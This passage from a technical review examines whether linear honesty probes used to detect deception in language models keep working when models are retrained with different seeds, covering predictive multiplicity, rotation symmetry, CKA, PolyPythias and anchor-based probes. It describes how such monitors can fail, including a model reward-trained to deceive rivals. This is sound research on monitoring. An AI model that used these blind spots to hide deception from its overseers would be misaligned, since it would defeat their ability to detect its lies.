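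McCoy and colleagues conjectured that also repeating the pretraining would increase the variation. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times. On a sentence-similarity task, the models' scores correlated with human ratings at 0.87–0.90. But the models differed in how strongly they associated occupations with a gender, and the correlation between those associations and US employment statistics ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Changing either the pretraining or the fine-tuning seed could shift how much the models relied on such shortcuts.

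Some of the measured spread between runs is noise from using a finite test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports results from fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on a paraphrase task. The standard deviation of the test error was 0.80 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. The paper estimates that these figures would be 0.21 and 2.08 on an unlimited test set. By that estimate, test-set noise accounted for about 93% of the variance between runs of the smaller model, but only 14% for the larger.

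### How far two equally accurate detectors can disagree

Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, studied conflicts over individual examples. A prediction problem has predictive multiplicity if models of nearly equal accuracy give conflicting predictions. Let h₀ be the model in use, with error rate R(h₀), and let S be the set of competing models of the same type whose error rate is at most R(h₀) + ε, where ε is a small tolerance. Over n examples, they define two measures:

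ambiguity = (1/n) Σᵢ max over h in S of 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

discrepancy = max over h in S of (1/n) Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

The term 1[…] equals 1 when the two predictions differ and 0 otherwise. Ambiguity is the share of examples on which at least one competitor predicts differently from the model in use. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if a single competitor replaced that model.

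Suppose two lie detectors each classify 95% of 1,000 transcripts correctly, so each makes 50 errors. With only two possible verdicts, the detectors disagree exactly when one is wrong and the other is right. If they share k errors, they disagree on 100 − 2k transcripts, which is 0 if they make all the same errors and 100 if they share none.

Two equally accurate detectors disagree most when they share no errors. Suppose 50 of 1,000 transcripts contain lies. One detector never flags anything, so it misses all 50 lies. The other flags every lie but also flags 50 honest transcripts. They disagree on 100 transcripts, and although both are 95% accurate, only the second is useful as a monitor.

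With more detectors, ambiguity can far exceed discrepancy. For example, if 20 detectors each make 50 errors on 1,000 transcripts, and no two misjudge the same transcript, replacing one detector with another changes 100 verdicts, a discrepancy of 10%. But on every transcript, one detector disagrees with the other 19, so ambiguity is 100%.

Marx and colleagues prove that discrepancy is at most 2R(h₀) + ε, where R(h₀) is the baseline model's error rate and ε is the extra error allowed in a competing model. The bound rises as detectors become less accurate. Two detectors with 95% accuracy on familiar lies can disagree on at most 10% of those cases, but if both drop to 70% on an unfamiliar type, they could disagree on as many as 60%. The ImageNet classifiers did disagree more on unfamiliar images. Pairs of ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 16% of ordinary images and 51% of ObjectNet images, although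 their average accuracy on ObjectNet hardly varied.

Marx and colleagues also measured both quantities on a dataset used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. One model that was 1% less accurate than the best model gave a different prediction for over 17% of people. For 44% of people, the prediction depended on which of the similarly accurate models was used.

*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) cites a rule that two models trained with different seeds disagree about as often as each one errs. By this rule, the two lie detectors would disagree on 50 transcripts and have half of their errors in common. The rule is only approximate. Pairs of McCoy and colleagues' models disagreed on 6.9% of the ordinary test examples, less than half their error rate of about 16%.

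### Measurements on language models and safety classifiers

Among classifiers whose disagreement has been measured, those used in content moderation are the closest to deception detectors. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (Gomez, Machado and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned a toxic-text classifier 40 times with different seeds and kept the 35 copies that performed about as well as a public reference version. On average, two copies disagreed on 8.3% of texts, but at least two of the 35 disagreed on 34% of texts. The copies disagreed on some texts that human annotators had labeled unanimously.

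Their figures also suggest that all the copies shared much of the loss in accuracy on unfamiliar data. The reference version was 83.4% accurate on data like its training set and 58.1% accurate on DynaHate, a set of texts designed to be hard for such classifiers. Average disagreement among the copies rose only from 6.8% on the familiar data to 8.4% on DynaHate, whereas it tripled in the ImageNet result. If the copies were about as accurate as the reference version, two of them would share roughly 80% of their errors on the familiar data and 90% on DynaHate.

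In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, with five seeds on 13 language tasks. On BoolQ, a set of yes–no questions, accuracy averaged 85.05%, with a standard deviation of only 0.24 points, but two copies trained with different seeds gave different answers to 5.2% of the questions. On a harder task, deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the standard deviation was 2.8 points and the copies disagreed 21% of the time.

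The paper's most striking example is inconsistent with its reported accuracy. It reports an average accuracy of 90.34% on the paraphrase task MRPC, but also that two copies were both correct on only 52.33% of examples. Two models with that accuracy must both be correct on at least 80%.

Seeds can also change what the monitored model does. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), researchers fine-tuned models five times on the same data and measured how often they complied with harmful requests. The largest spread was in a small Llama model, which scored from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds, though random sampling of the answers may have contributed. A similar shift in how often a model lies would change the set of lies a detector should catch.

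Some safety classifiers look much steadier. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports generally low standard deviations in F1 over three training seeds for a model that flags harmful prompts, including on datasets it wasn't trained on. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts the model catches with the share of its flags that are correct. As the BoolQ result shows, an overall score can stay steady across seeds while the verdicts on individual cases change.

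More training data seems to make results more consistent, at least up to a point. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) trained a similar classifier on four random subsets of each size. The standard deviation of its overall F1 fell from 0.016 with 500 examples to 0.003 with 1,000, and was 0.005 with 5,000. With only four subsets per size, the difference between 1,000 and 5,000 examples means little.

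### Why training does not fix how a model represents honesty

A language model's training loss depends on its outputs. The loss doesn't specify where the model should store the difference between a lie and an honest answer, or whether to store it in one place.

A little algebra shows how much freedom this leaves. Suppose a later part of the network multiplies the activation h by a matrix A. Rotate every activation with a matrix R, and replace A with AR⁻¹. The result is

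(AR⁻¹)(Rh) = Ah

so the outputs and the loss stay exactly the same. Now let deception contribute (1, 0) to an activation and honesty (−1, 0), and let R be a quarter turn. The contributions become (0, 1) and (0, −1). A frozen probe with w = (1, 0) scores both as 0, while a refitted probe separates them perfectly. How similar separately trained networks turn out to be in practice is an empirical matter, and a rotation is the mildest difference they could have.

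Two copies could also reach the same output from different information. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes conflicting predictions from what it calls decision-basis multiplicity, where models make the same prediction but rely on different evidence. Two copies of a chat model might tell the same lies in the same transcripts, one mainly because of an instruction and the other mainly because of an incentive in the scenario. A probe that detects obedience to instructions would work on the first copy but not the second, and comparing the copies' outputs would not reveal this.

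### Why the training examples do not fix the probe

A probe has the same problem even when the monitored model never changes. Its score is w · h + b. If a direction u is at right angles to every training activation, then u · h = 0 for all of them, and w and w + u give identical scores on the training data. With 2,000 training activations of 8,192 entries each, there are at least 6,192 independent directions like this. The two probes give different scores on any new response whose activation has a component along u.

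Logistic regression gives repeatable results because its penalty sets the component along such directions to zero, so the penalty determines the choice between these probes, not any evidence about honesty. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) dropped a logistic-regression truth probe from its main analysis for a related reason. The paper aimed to attribute behaviour to specific features, which required a direction that did not depend on the fitting method's settings.

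*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) gives a clear example. A system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model is supposed to tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. Jayabahu fitted a probe to read the true bit, using only conversations with allies. In those conversations the true bit always matches the answer the model is supposed to give, so a probe could fit the labels by learning either one. In conversations with rivals the two are opposites, so a probe that tracks the true bit should have an AUROC near 1, and one that tracks the prescribed answer should have an AUROC near 0.

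Two probes on one copy of Llama-3.1-8B were equally accurate on one set of conversations but differed sharply on another. Jayabahu fitted a probe under one system prompt and froze it, then fitted a new probe under each of 14 other prompts. Under one of these prompts, the frozen and refitted probes both classified every held-out ally conversation correctly. On the same rival conversations, the frozen probe scored 0.986 and the refitted one 0.080. Across all 14 prompts, the refitted probes' scores ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, and the frozen probe's from 0.875 to 1.000.

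This complicates the refit test, because a refitted probe that does badly on a retrained model may have been fit to a different feature, even if the model still represents honesty in a readable form. Jayabahu recommends reporting frozen and refitted probes side by side. That may not help much for separately pretrained models, since a frozen probe could fail only because the coordinates have changed.

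Including rival conversations in the probe's training data resolves this ambiguity, because the true bit and the prescribed answer differ in those conversations. On a Gemma-2-9B model trained with rewards to deceive rivals, probes fitted on both kinds of conversation reached an AUROC of 1.000. Other ambiguities remained. When Jayabahu froze such probes and applied them to a version of the game where the model must infer the bit from a comparison, AUROC fell as low as 0.282, although refitted probes reached 1.000. Mixed training also requires labelled examples of deception, which evaluators usually lack.

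The game is artificial because its answers are one character long and the prompt states the truth, but more natural deception data shows a similar effect. In Yoo and Skapars's label-guided search, the best probe scored 0.929 on the insider-trading reports, compared with 0.706 for the ordinary fit. The role-playing examples were therefore compatible with a probe that did much better on those reports than the one ordinary fitting produced.

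### The same problem in explanations of networks

A similar problem arises when researchers try to explain how a network computes its answers. They often look for a circuit, a small part of the network that reproduces some behaviour on its own. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that several different explanations can meet the usual criteria for a good one. It studied networks small enough that researchers could check every candidate, and found several circuits that reproduced the behaviour without error, several valid interpretations of a single circuit, and several algorithms that matched the network's internal computation perfectly.

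*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports the same problem in larger language models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters, though their different circuits carried out the same function. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of the neurons that a typical explanation would name, in pretrained language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. If probes behave similarly, they would be most likely to disagree on borderline cases of deception.

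*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) makes a similar argument about steering, where a researcher adds a vector v to a model's activations to change its behaviour. To a first approximation, this changes the output by Jv, where the matrix J measures how sensitive the output is to each activation entry. If Jv₀ = 0 for some nonzero v₀, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect, so behaviour alone cannot identify the "true" vector.

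They also derived two truthfulness vectors for Qwen2.5-3B by different methods. The vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.32, so they pointed in somewhat opposite directions, but their effects on the output differed negligibly. This experiment is less convincing than the algebra, because two vectors that barely affect the output would give this result too.

These findings about circuits and steering concern different explanations of one set of weights. They support the claim that a good validation score doesn't make a probe's direction unique, but they don't measure what happens when a developer trains the model again.

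### How much variation to expect in honesty probes

The figures for images, grammar and toxic text can't be used to estimate how much honesty probes vary. Even within one set of 50 image classifiers, the standard deviation was 0.002 on one unfamiliar test and 0.024 on another. Researchers also choose many stress tests because they expect them to reveal weaknesses, so the published spreads are probably larger than those on a randomly chosen new dataset.

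McCoy and colleagues retrained the classifier itself, whereas an honesty probe reads the activations of a model trained mostly for other purposes. Refitting the probe can compensate for a rotation of those activations, which would make its score vary less than the underlying representation.

Jayabahu reports a small comparison of three reward-training runs of Gemma-2-9B that differed only in seed. The probe fitted on ally conversations had a mean AUROC of 0.006 with a standard deviation of 0.005, and the probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 in all three runs. The runs agree closely, but scores this close to 0 and 1 have almost no room to vary, and all three runs started from the same pretrained weights.

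## How alike are the internals of models that differ only in pretraining seed?

If two models that differ only in pretraining seed have nearly identical activations, a frozen honesty probe trained on one will also work on the other. If they hold the same information in different coordinates, the probe will work only after it is refitted to the second model. If they hold different information, even a refitted probe may fail.

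Researchers have compared the outputs, attention patterns and grammatical knowledge of models that differ only in pretraining seed, and nearly all of those models were small. Nobody appears to have compared honesty probes across seeds.

### If the second model is a rotated copy of the first

Suppose the second model's activations are h' = Qh, where Q is a rotation, a matrix that changes directions but preserves lengths and angles. Rotating the probe in the same way gives w' = Qw, and

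w' · h' = (Qw) · (Qh) = w · h

Every response gets the same score as before, so AUROC, the false-positive rate and the individual flags don't change. Ordinary fitting finds this rotated probe without using Q. The difference in means rotates with the activations, and the penalty in logistic regression depends only on the length of w, which a rotation doesn't change.

A frozen probe still points along w, but the right direction is now Qw. If Q is random, the two directions are unrelated, and their squared cosine averages 1/d in d dimensions. The typical cosine is therefore about 1/√d, or about 0.016 for activations with 4,096 entries and 0.011 for the 8,192 entries of Llama-3.3-70B.

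At a cosine of 0.016, the frozen probe picks up almost no signal. Suppose a refitted probe reaches an AUROC of 0.99, and the noise in the activations is normally distributed and equally large in every direction. The average lie and the average honest answer are then 3.3 standard deviations apart along Qw, but only about 0.05 apart along w. That separation gives the frozen probe an AUROC of 0.51, or 0.49 if the cosine is -0.016 instead.

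Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, so a probe is more likely to score very high or very low by chance. If the honesty direction accounted for a tenth of the variance among responses of the same kind, a random direction could easily score 0.77 or 0.23. A single frozen probe that reaches 0.75 on a second model is therefore weak evidence that the models share a direction, unless random directions score clearly worse.

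Two models' activations could also differ by more than a rotation. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, consider h' = Ah for any invertible matrix A, which may stretch some directions and shrink others. The probe w' = (A⁻¹)ᵀw gives every response the same score as before, so an equally good probe always exists, but fitting may not find it. For example, if A shrinks the honesty direction tenfold, the equivalent probe needs a weight ten times as large in that direction, and the usual penalty on squared weights becomes a hundred times as large for that weight. With that penalty, refitting is guaranteed to return an equivalent probe only if the activations have been rotated, reflected or shifted.

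### When the rotation argument fits a transformer

A transformer can be rotated in this way without changing its output, at least in the residual stream, where most honesty probes read. *SliceGPT* (2024) uses this fact to compress models. Between blocks, many transformers apply RMSNorm, which divides the activation vector by its root-mean-square size. A rotation doesn't change that size, so

RMSNorm(Qh) = Q · RMSNorm(h)

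One can therefore rotate the whole residual stream and undo the rotation in the weights that read from it.

Llama models use RMSNorm, but BERT, GPT-2 and the Pythia models use LayerNorm, which first subtracts the average of the vector's entries. As *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the subtraction singles out the direction in which all entries are equal, so an arbitrary rotation does not pass through LayerNorm unchanged as it does through RMSNorm. *SliceGPT* avoids this problem by moving the subtraction into neighbouring weights.

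The symmetry also depends on where the probe reads. Inside a feed-forward layer, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so in general the neurons can be reordered but not rotated without changing what the model computes. In attention, the query vectors can be multiplied by any invertible matrix, including one that stretches them, if the key vectors are changed to compensate. A penalised probe on the query or key vectors could therefore score differently on two models that compute the same function.

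None of this shows that separate training runs produce rotated copies. The best test is in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025). Averaging the weights of two separately trained models normally gives a model that barely works, because matching parts sit in different places. Theus and colleagues first aligned one model with the other, using only changes that leave its output the same, and then moved in a straight line between the two sets of weights. The loss barrier is the largest excess loss along that line.

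| Alignment | Vision model, CIFAR-10 | Vision model, CIFAR-100 | Small GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Learned, with the residual stream only reordered | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned, with the residual stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

For the vision models, rotating the residual stream and doing some reordering elsewhere removed the barrier completely. The rotation looked arbitrary. Its eigenvalue angles (how far it turns different planes) were spread roughly evenly around the circle, and training the alignment further changed it only slightly. A frozen direction should do no better than a random one under such a rotation.

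The language models fit the idealisation less well, since a barrier of 0.41 remained. That figure comes from one pair of six-layer models trained on a collection of books. The barrier also measures loss on ordinary text, and that loss might hardly change even if the two models represented honesty differently.

### What a similarity score can miss

Researchers often compare networks with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019. CKA scores how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs, from 0 to 1. According to *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), one advantage of CKA was that it could match representations in networks with different random starting weights.

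To compute it, a researcher runs the same n inputs through both models and stores the activations as the rows of two matrices, X and Y, after subtracting the average from each column. The linear version, as given in *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator grows with the covariance between the two models' activations, and the denominator corrects for how much each model's activations vary.

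If the second model's activations Y are a rotated copy of the first model's activations X, then Y = XQ, where Q is the rotation. The rotation cancels out of all three norms in CKA, so CKA is exactly 1, but a frozen probe does no better than guessing on average. Because CKA is designed to ignore rotations, a high score doesn't show whether a frozen probe will work on the second model.

A high score doesn't guarantee that a refitted probe will work either. Suppose each model has two activation entries. Both models share the first, which has a variance of 1. The second has a variance of 0.01 and is unrelated between the models. Dividing out the number of inputs, the numerator is 1² = 1 and each norm in the denominator is √(1² + 0.01²), so

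CKA = 1 / (1 + 0.0001) ≈ 0.9999

If the second entry encodes honesty in one model and something irrelevant in the other, a refitted probe works on the first model and fails on the other, but this difference has almost no effect on CKA. This is because CKA weights each direction by its squared variance, while a probe works only if its signal is large compared with the noise in the same direction.

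The opposite error is also possible. If the models share only the low-variance entry and their high-variance entries are unrelated, CKA is about 0.0001, yet a refitted probe could read the shared entry equally well in both. Superposition, where a network stores several features in overlapping directions, can distort alignment scores further.

Some reports of stability across seeds use CKA less directly. *Logic Before Language* (2026) computed CKA between the layers of each model and compared the resulting patterns across three seeds. The patterns were very similar, so representations changed from layer to layer in much the same way in each model. But the study didn't compare activations between seeds, and its runs all began from the same partly trained transformer blocks.

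### Fifty Pythia models

Much of the evidence on pretraining seeds comes from the models released in *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025). *PolyPythias* adds 45 models to Pythia, a family of open language models built for research. The new models cover nine seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, which makes ten runs per size with the originals. All use the same text, code and settings. In the standard runs, the seed changes both the initial weights and the composition of the training batches.

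Accuracy on standard benchmarks was mostly consistent across seeds, but the individual answers were not. The team measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On two sets of science questions, agreement (κ) between a model and the original run of the same size rose to about 0.7 early in training, then settled near 0.5. If the answers are spread evenly over four options, a κ of 0.5 means two runs pick the same answer on about 62% of questions. The team suspects that agreement was higher early because all the models began with the same wrong answers.

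They also trained probes for seven linguistic tasks, including parts of speech, named entities, sentiment and topic. The probes' scores followed similar paths for every seed, and the team concluded that the representations remain similar. The models thus passed the refit test, in which each probe is trained and tested on the same model. The study measured angles between probes only for successive checkpoints of the same run, so it doesn't show whether a frozen probe would work on another seed.

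These results may not carry over to honesty. Parts of speech help a model predict almost every token, so training pushes every run to represent them. The difference between a lie and an honest answer affects far fewer predictions, so its representation may vary more between seeds.

Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters, seeds 3 and 4, were outliers. Their training loss spiked, and their final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for that size. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) found that their output probabilities also differed from the other seeds' by much more than usual. No other size had an outlier. A developer would probably notice such a run and discard it, so the variation among ordinary runs matters more for models that reach users.

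### Initial weights or data order

The PolyPythias release includes six extra runs at 160 million parameters to separate the effects of initial weights and data order. Three are labelled as changing only the data order, and three as changing only the initial weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) used the three data-order runs and three of the standard runs, and added two models that share a data order but have different initial weights.

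They studied subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another through data that seems unrelated to the trait. They fine-tuned a "teacher" to favour a particular animal, had it write sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a "student" on those numbers. They measured how much more likely the student was to name the animal than control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The table shows how often a student was more likely than every control to name the animal, and by how much in those cases.

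| Teacher and student (Pythia) | Students that beat every control | Median increase among them, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

Sharing initial weights helped far more than sharing the data order. One explanation is that models with the same initial weights keep partly compatible internals, even after training on 300 billion tokens in a different order. If so, a frozen probe would be most likely to work across runs that share those weights.

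The evidence for this is indirect, because subliminal learning measures how fine-tuning on one model's output changes another model, not whether their activations use the same coordinates. The pattern was reversed in a second family, OLMo, where 48% of students beat every control when the models shared a training corpus but not initial weights, compared with 37% when they shared initial weights but not a corpus. Replacing the whole corpus is a bigger change than reordering it, which may explain the difference.

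### Larger models give more similar outputs

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used five of the Pythia seeds at each size to follow how similar the models' predictions become during training. For each context, they calculated the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two models' probabilities for the next token:

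KL = Σ p(s) log [p(s) / p'(s)]

Here p(s) and p'(s) are the probabilities that the two models give to token s. The divergence is zero when the models agree exactly. Averaged over 4,662 tokens of held-out text, it went through four phases:

- **Up to about step 16,** all models give nearly equal probability to every token, and the divergence hardly changes.
- **From step 16 to 256,** the models learn how common each token is and become much more alike.
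- **From step 256 to 2,000,** they begin to use context and quickly become less alike.
- **From step 2,000 to the end,** they slowly become more alike again.

The models kept getting better at predicting text throughout, so during the third phase each run was approaching the same target in a different way. In the last phase, larger models converged faster, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they began. Models from the MultiBERTs, a set of 25 BERT models that differ only in seed, showed the same last two phases, but their saved checkpoints start too late to show the first two.

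The models converged unevenly. By the end of training, they agreed well on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of". They agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and on rare tokens they were further apart than before training. An honesty probe is more likely to depend on how a model handles content and context than on its use of "the", so the average divergence may understate the differences between seeds that matter to a probe.

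The effect of size is encouraging for monitoring large models. The study may even understate it, because the five seeds included seed 3, one of the outliers at 410 million parameters. But Llama-3.3-70B is about 170 times the size of the largest model in the study. Similar outputs also don't imply similar internal coordinates, since a copy of a model with rotated coordinates has zero divergence from the original.

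### Attention heads and layers

Attention patterns are easier to compare across seeds than activations, because rotating the residual stream leaves them unchanged. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) examines attention heads that attend to the token just before the current one. Attention heads move information between tokens, and this kind is simple and useful enough that most models should develop it. Trott measured this attention in nine Pythia seeds at each of four sizes, at 16 points in training, using short stories as input.

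The heads appeared at about step 1,000 in every run. Their growth curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between pairs of same-size models with different seeds. Trott found that their location was much less consistent. In the smallest model, for example, the strongest such head was in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others.

If honesty representations vary in the same way, refitting a probe at the same layer of a new model could give a worse score even though another layer would do as well as before. A fair refit test should therefore choose the layer again for each model. Trott's result is only weak evidence that honesty representations vary this way, because he studied one simple kind of head and measured where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the models' predictions.

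In *All Roads Lead to Rome?* (2023), Ren, Guo and colleagues compared activations at each layer of the 25 MultiBERTs. For each pair of models, they trained an invertible neural network to turn one model's activations into the other's, then measured the distance that remained. It was about 0.02 in layers 1 to 6 and rose from 0.03 to over 0.06 in layers 7 to 12. After fine-tuning, it stayed about the same in the early layers but reached 0.12 in the deepest ones. These distances aren't adjusted for the size of the activations, so larger activations in deep layers could account for part of the rise.

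Honesty probes usually read from the middle or later part of a network, where these models differed more. Fine-tuning also widened the differences between these models, and chat models have been extensively fine-tuned.

Ren and colleagues then tested whether the maps preserve behaviour. They took two models fine-tuned for the same task, used each map to convert the first model's last-layer activations, and fed the results to the second model's classifier. On a two-class sentiment task, accuracy was 74% with the invertible network but only 54% with a linear map, close to guessing. On a three-way inference task, accuracy was 76% with the invertible network and 37% with a linear map.

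The poor results may come from how the maps were fitted, so they may not be strong evidence against the rotation argument, even though a rotation is a linear map. Both models had learned the task, so their last layers should separate the classes in a form that a simple classifier can read, and a linear map that carried over just that separation would have been enough. A more flexible network without the invertibility constraint got closer to the second model's activations than the invertible one did, yet scored only 64% and 30%. As with CKA, activations could be close overall without preserving the information a classifier needs.

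D'Amour and colleagues found that BERT's associations between occupations and gender vary with the seed, and *The MultiBERTs* (2021) estimates how much of such variation comes from pretraining. For each pretraining seed, the researchers trained five models to work out whom a pronoun refers to, then scored each model for gender bias. The average scores for each pretraining seed had a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with 0.05 for randomly mixed groups of five models. Most of the variation between seeds therefore came from pretraining. When the researchers trained 25 more pronoun models on a subset of the seeds, one seed still clearly differed from the others.

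### Sparse autoencoders have seeds of their own

Sparse autoencoders are another way to look for honesty inside a model. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Ideally, each entry, called a latent, stands for one understandable feature. Some researchers hope a list of these features could help verify that a model will never lie.

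In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) tested whether autoencoders learn the same features when only the autoencoder's seed changes. They kept the language model, the data and its order fixed. Each latent has an encoder vector, which detects a feature, and a decoder vector, which writes it back. The researchers paired the latents of two autoencoders to make the pairs as similar as possible overall, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared only if both pairings matched the same two latents and both kinds of vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

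Two autoencoders with 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features, and two with about 32,000 latents, trained on Pythia-160M, shared 42%. Even among nine autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of latents appeared in only one. Many of those latents had clear meanings, so a single autoencoder probably misses understandable features that another would find.

The overlap fell as the dictionary grew and rose with longer training. An older type of autoencoder, with a different activation function and sparsity penalty, was more consistent. Earlier studies of small autoencoders of this type on GPT-2 had found over 90% overlap.

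None of this variation comes from the language model, whose weights never changed, so it gives a baseline for comparing two models this way. If autoencoders trained on two Pythia seeds shared 40% of their features, the models could still be as alike as this method can show, because two autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model share only 42%. Similarly, if a "deception" latent appears in the autoencoder for one training run but not in the autoencoder for another, the difference may come only from retraining the autoencoder.

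### The state of direct evidence

No published study appears to have run a truth or honesty probe across the seeds of PolyPythias, the MultiBERTs or a similar family. The nearest test compares a trained model with an untrained one. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random ones and fitted four kinds of truth probe to its activations on statements about animals. AUROC on held-out statements was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for all four probes on the trained weights. The truth direction therefore comes from training rather than from fitting the probe. The experiment does not show whether a second training run would produce the same direction, or one that is equally easy to read.

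Researchers could run part of the missing experiment on the public model families by fitting a truth probe to each of the ten Pythia-410M runs and applying it to the other nine. Cho and colleagues obtained usable truth probes on models as small as 124 million parameters, so the Pythia-410M models are probably large enough.

These models cannot deceive strategically. The largest PolyPythias have 410 million parameters and no chat training, and the MultiBERTs fill in missing words and cannot hold a conversation. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten Llama-2-7B models trained with different seeds, but the checkpoints were not public as of their paper.

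## Can a probe fitted on one model read another that was pretrained separately?

A frozen probe fails on a rotated copy of its model because the probe's weights refer to coordinates that the copy doesn't share. But rotation doesn't change the angles between activations, so a probe works on both models if it is fitted on each activation's angles to the activations of a fixed set of examples.

The largest test of this idea on language models moved probes between models from different developers, and most probes kept most of their accuracy. The test did not include two training runs of one model, and none of its tasks involved deception.

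### Describing an activation by its angles

The method, known as relative representations, comes from Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*. They call the fixed examples anchors. To move a probe from one model to another, a researcher takes these steps:

1. Choose k anchors, such as 300 prompts. They need no labels.
2. Run the anchors through the first model and store their activations, h(a₁) to h(aₖ).
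3. For each training example x, compute the angle between its activation and that of each anchor:

   θⱼ(x) = arccos [ h(x) · h(aⱼ) / (‖h(x)‖ ‖h(aⱼ)‖) ]

4. Fit an ordinary linear probe to these lists of k angles.
5. Run the same anchors through the second model, compute the angles there, and apply the probe unchanged.

Moschella and colleagues used the cosine, while later work on language models uses the angle. In both versions the list has k entries regardless of the model's width, so the two models can differ in width.

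A small example uses three anchors and two-dimensional activations. In model A, anchors 1, 2 and 3 are at (1, 0), (0, −1) and (−1, 0). A lie has an activation of length 1 at 30 degrees from the horizontal axis, and an honest answer has one at 150 degrees. The probe's score is the activation's angle to anchor 3 minus its angle to anchor 1. Model B is model A rotated by 90 degrees, with every activation twice as long. Model C is model B with (2, 0) added to every activation.

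| | Angle to anchor 1 | Angle to anchor 2 | Angle to anchor 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie, models A and B | 30° | 120° | 150° | 120 |
| Honest answer, models A and B | 150° | 120° | 30° | −120 |
| Lie, model C | 15° | 60° | 105° | 90 |
| Honest answer, model C | 105° | 60° | 15° | −90 |

An ordinary probe with w = (1, 0) scores the two responses 0.87 and −0.87 in model A, but scores both −1 in model B. The anchored probe gives identical scores in A and B. In model C it still ranks the lie above the honest answer, but a threshold of 100 would miss the lie. Rotation, reflection and rescaling preserve angles, but a shift does not, and Moschella and colleagues rely on the normalisation inside many networks to keep activations roughly centred.

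They tested the method across training seeds with small autoencoders, which compress an image and then reconstruct it. They trained five seeds on each of four datasets, then joined the compressing half of one run to the reconstructing half of another. The mean squared error was about 101 with ordinary activations and about 8 with relative representations, compared with about 3 when both halves came from the same run. On one dataset the joined halves had a mean error of 18 with a standard deviation of 12, so some combinations matched much worse than others.

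In a second experiment, they trained text classifiers on the output of one pretrained transformer and applied them to the output of another, using two versions of BERT and two related models. When sorting questions by type, the classifiers had an F1 score of 88 on the original transformer and 76 on a different one. Classifiers that used ordinary activations scored 21 when applied to a different transformer.

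### Whether models share the same angles

Anchors help only if the two models arrange the same examples in similar ways. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that capable models increasingly do. It reports that as vision models and language models get larger, they measure the distance between data points more and more alike, and it proposes that all of them are converging on one statistical model of reality.

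Part of that evidence may come from how researchers measured similarity. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that wider models get higher similarity scores by chance, and deeper models have more pairs of layers from which researchers can report the best match. To correct for both, they shuffled which image went with which caption, recomputed the scores, and counted only similarity above the shuffled scores.

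After the correction, the correlation between language models' capability and their CKA with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed near 0.85 when similarity was measured only by whether two models give an example the same nearest neighbours. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which examples are close to each other, but not on how far apart they are. An anchored probe uses the actual angles, so shared neighbours alone would not guarantee that it transfers.

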